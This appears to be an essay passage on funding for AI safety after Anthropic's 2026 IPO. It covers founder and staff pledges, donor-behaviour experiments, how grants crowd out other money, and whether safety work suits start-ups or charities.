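Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report carried by KSL, puts the company's value at the listing at $1.5 trillion. The seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price.

Anthropic is giving too. *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* (2026) reports that the fund, the founders' pledges and a scheme for matching staff donations together cover roughly 20% of the company. About half of the staff take part in the matching scheme, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. Anthropic matches shares given by longer-serving employees three to one, and those given by newer employees one to one. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion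 to charity*, summarising a TechCrunch estimate, values the fund at about $80 billion, staff pledges at $23 billion and the company's match at $53 billion.

Those values assume a share price of about $95. By 24 November the price had fallen below the listing price of $83, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. That would reduce the $156 billion to less than $137 billion. The founders can also withdraw their pledges, according to the same article. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and some will put them into donor-advised funds, where the money may stay for years before reaching a charity.

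Much of the money will also go to other causes. Anthropic's fund has started with $200 million to study how AI affects workers, and charities for poverty and animal welfare are preparing for donations from its staff. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe roughly estimates that wealth from leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving, according to the Associated Press. If 5% of that went to AI safety, it would be $1.85 billion a year, about as much as all the funders in the table expect to give in 2026.

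Doubling the money would lower the field's neglectedness score by only 0.6 points. If returns are logarithmic and annual spending is a fair measure of the field's resources, an extra dollar would do half as much good. The same 30 to 60 grantmakers would each have to give out $62 million to $123 million a year. Good grantmakers and founders would therefore become more valuable as money became less scarce.

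Some kinds of money would stay scarce. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, so it can't use this wealth directly, however much it grows. Donors with no ties to the industry would matter more to such assessors than their share of total funding suggests. These donors are rarer than they look. Moskovitz, for example, was an early investor in Anthropic, though he and Tuna have moved that stake into a non-profit so as not to profit personally. Anthropic's fund has also ruled out lobbying and political donations.

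A large donor could make the most difference to physical projects. By the estimate in *The Four Pillars*, respirators for American critical workers would cost about 0.6% of what the fund may be worth. One grant from a donor of that size could end the neglect of mask stockpiles in the United States, but no single grant could fill the AI Office's vacancies.

Donors who expect charities to receive more money soon also have a reason to give sooner. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, reasoned in December 2025 that if charities were about to receive far more money, his donations would do more good before it arrived. Coefficient Giving agrees that money now is worth more to organisations than money in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. Transformer discloses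 that Coefficient Giving is its main funder and that Kaufman has donated to its publisher.

An organisation that grows in expectation of donations is in trouble if they don't come. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, after its founder Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had put more than $530 million into over 70 AI-related companies, laboratories and individuals. Most of that money seems to have gone into Anthropic, as an investment. The Seattle Times' *How the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried’s crypto empire has disrupted AI* reports that some recipients no longer knew whether they could spend their money, and that courts might demand some of it back. A charity that expects Anthropic money in 2027 would be safer waiting to hire staff until the shares have been sold and the donation has arrived.

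### Do donors respond to neglect?

The best-known experiment on a related question suggests that existing funding, rather than neglect, attracts donations. List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, wrote to 3,000 households in Florida asking for help to buy computers for a new environmental policy centre at a university. They told some households that the centre had already raised 10% of the cost of a computer, others 33% and others 67%. Households told 67% gave nearly six times as much in total as those told 10%, because more of them gave and their average gift was larger.

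Earlier donations may attract further ones for two reasons. Donors may treat them as evidence of quality, since somebody else has presumably looked at the project and approved it. Donors may also be more likely to give when only a third of the price is still needed, because a purchase such as a computer is useful only once it is fully paid for. Both explanations could apply to a new testing laboratory, which needs a minimum sum before it can open.

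The experiment varied one appeal's progress toward its goal, so it doesn't show that donors dislike neglected causes. An appeal can be nearly complete in a field that gets almost no money. A fundraiser could say both that hardly anyone pays for independent checks on AI and that this laboratory has already raised two thirds of its budget.

No published trial seems to have compared gifts from donors who were told how little a cause receives with gifts from donors who weren't. A charity could easily run one by adding a sentence about total spending on the problem to a random half of its fundraising letters. Until someone does, claims that neglect attracts or repels ordinary donors are mostly guesses.

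Professional funders say they look for neglect, but it is less clear whether they act on it. Astralis says its purpose is to fund neglected work, and Coefficient Giving aims for problems that are both important and neglected. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* tentatively describes the Survival and Flourishing Fund as having once supported a wider range of causes, including more work on nuclear war. By 2025, about 86% of the fund's money went to AI. If funders were mainly following neglect, they would have moved away from AI as other donors arrived. They may have decided that the danger from AI had grown faster than the money. Coefficient Giving explains its own expansion partly by rapid AI progress and the possibility of transformative AI within a few years.

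Funding for AI safety has therefore grown fastest as AI has drawn more public attention. A small budget doesn't reliably attract donors to a cause that is rarely in the news.

### Displacing other money and drawing it in

The effect of a donation also depends on how other funders react to it. Suppose an assessor gets $4 million from a large foundation and $4 million from everyone else, and a new donor gives it another $1 million. The foundation could keep its grant unchanged, cut it so the assessor still has $8 million, or raise it to match the other donors. Suppose also that the foundation's next best project does 80% as much good per dollar as the assessor.

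| What the foundation does | Change in the assessor's budget | Overall gain, in dollars' worth of assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its grant at $4 million | +$1 million | $1 million |
| Keeps the assessor's total at $8 million | None | $0.8 million |
| Matches other donors | +$2 million | $1.2 million |

If the foundation cuts its grant to the assessor, it can spend the $1 million it saves on its next best project. If it matches the gift, it takes $1 million away from that project. A donor who looks only at the assessor's budget would therefore exaggerate the effect of the foundation's response, thinking the gift had achieved nothing in the first case and doubled in value in the second. The two cases would differ far more if the foundation's other projects were much worse than the assessor.

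This kind of matching already happens informally. When a grantee wants no more than half of its money from Good Ventures, each dollar from someone else can let it accept about one more from Good Ventures. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a formal match for a prize of $5 million to $20 million that will reward inspections between frontier AI companies. Tallinn will give at least $5 million, and up to $5 million more if other funders contribute.

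A more generous match doesn't necessarily persuade people to give more. For *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, Karlan and List (2007) sent letters to more than 50,000 past donors to an American non-profit. Offering a match raised the money received per letter by 19%, not counting the match itself, but offering $3 for each dollar donated worked no better than offering $1. Anthropic's employees give shares under very different conditions, so the result may not apply to them.

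Charities that receive a large grant can lose other donations because they fundraise less. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?*, studied more than 8,000 American charities and estimated that each dollar of government grants reduced private donations by about 75 cents. Nearly all of the drop came from reduced fundraising. A government or foundation that wants its grant to add to an assessor's budget could therefore ask the assessor to keep fundraising.

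### Start-ups and the work no customer buys

Investors have far more money than foundations. According to S&P Global (2026), companies that make generative AI applications raised $217.7 billion in the first half of 2026, about twice as much as in the whole of 2025. BlueDot Impact argues that more people should found companies that use investors' money to make AI safer. It suggests products such as simulated attacks on a customer's AI system, monitoring tools, model audits and insurance that costs less for safer systems.

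The argument is that a company can offer shares to its staff, which a non-profit can't, and can turn to many other investors if one loses interest. Its products can reach the hospitals, banks and government offices where people use AI, while much safety research stays inside AI companies or in papers. A company can also learn from its sales whether its work is useful, whereas a research group can survive for years by convincing grantmakers.

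BlueDot Impact also argues that other people won't necessarily fill a profitable gap quickly. Businesses had been taking payments online since the 1990s, but Stripe, which made this much easier for programmers, wasn't founded until 2010. Even if a safety product is bound to appear eventually, getting it six months sooner could matter when AI is changing fast.

Its authors, Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes, have an interest in the answer because Mawby is building an AI safety company and Landes works for BlueDot Impact, which runs a programme for founders. They still concede that many start-ups with a safety mission will drift into making AI more capable or into other, faster-growing markets, and that businesses won't pay for some important work.

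The difference in available money is also smaller than it seems. Investors put $626 million into safety companies in 2025, only slightly more than the $566 million that philanthropists gave and well under 1% of what generative AI companies raised. Investors may put in much more if safety products sell well, but so far most have chosen other kinds of AI company.

Sales are a good test of whether a product helps the person who buys it. A bank will soon stop paying for a monitoring tool that misses fraud. But if the tool catches fraud but misses a model deceiving people outside the bank, the bank may never find out and will keep paying. A company can therefore succeed commercially while its product fails at safety, and nobody could tell from its revenue.

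A founder choosing between a company and a charity can first ask who would pay for the result if it were bad news. Hospitals would pay to learn that their AI system leaks patient records, because they could fix the leak. Few companies would pay for a public report that their model is dangerous, for an investigator at a regulator, or for masks that sit in a warehouse until a pandemic. Such work needs donations, taxes or a law that requires someone to pay for it.

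Some funders, such as Macroscopic, now invest in companies as well as making grants. BlueDot Impact can give some of its seed grants to businesses. Coefficient Giving expects to make several investments in AI and biosecurity companies over the coming years. By default, it will donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that its grants for AI policy don't depend on how well those companies do.
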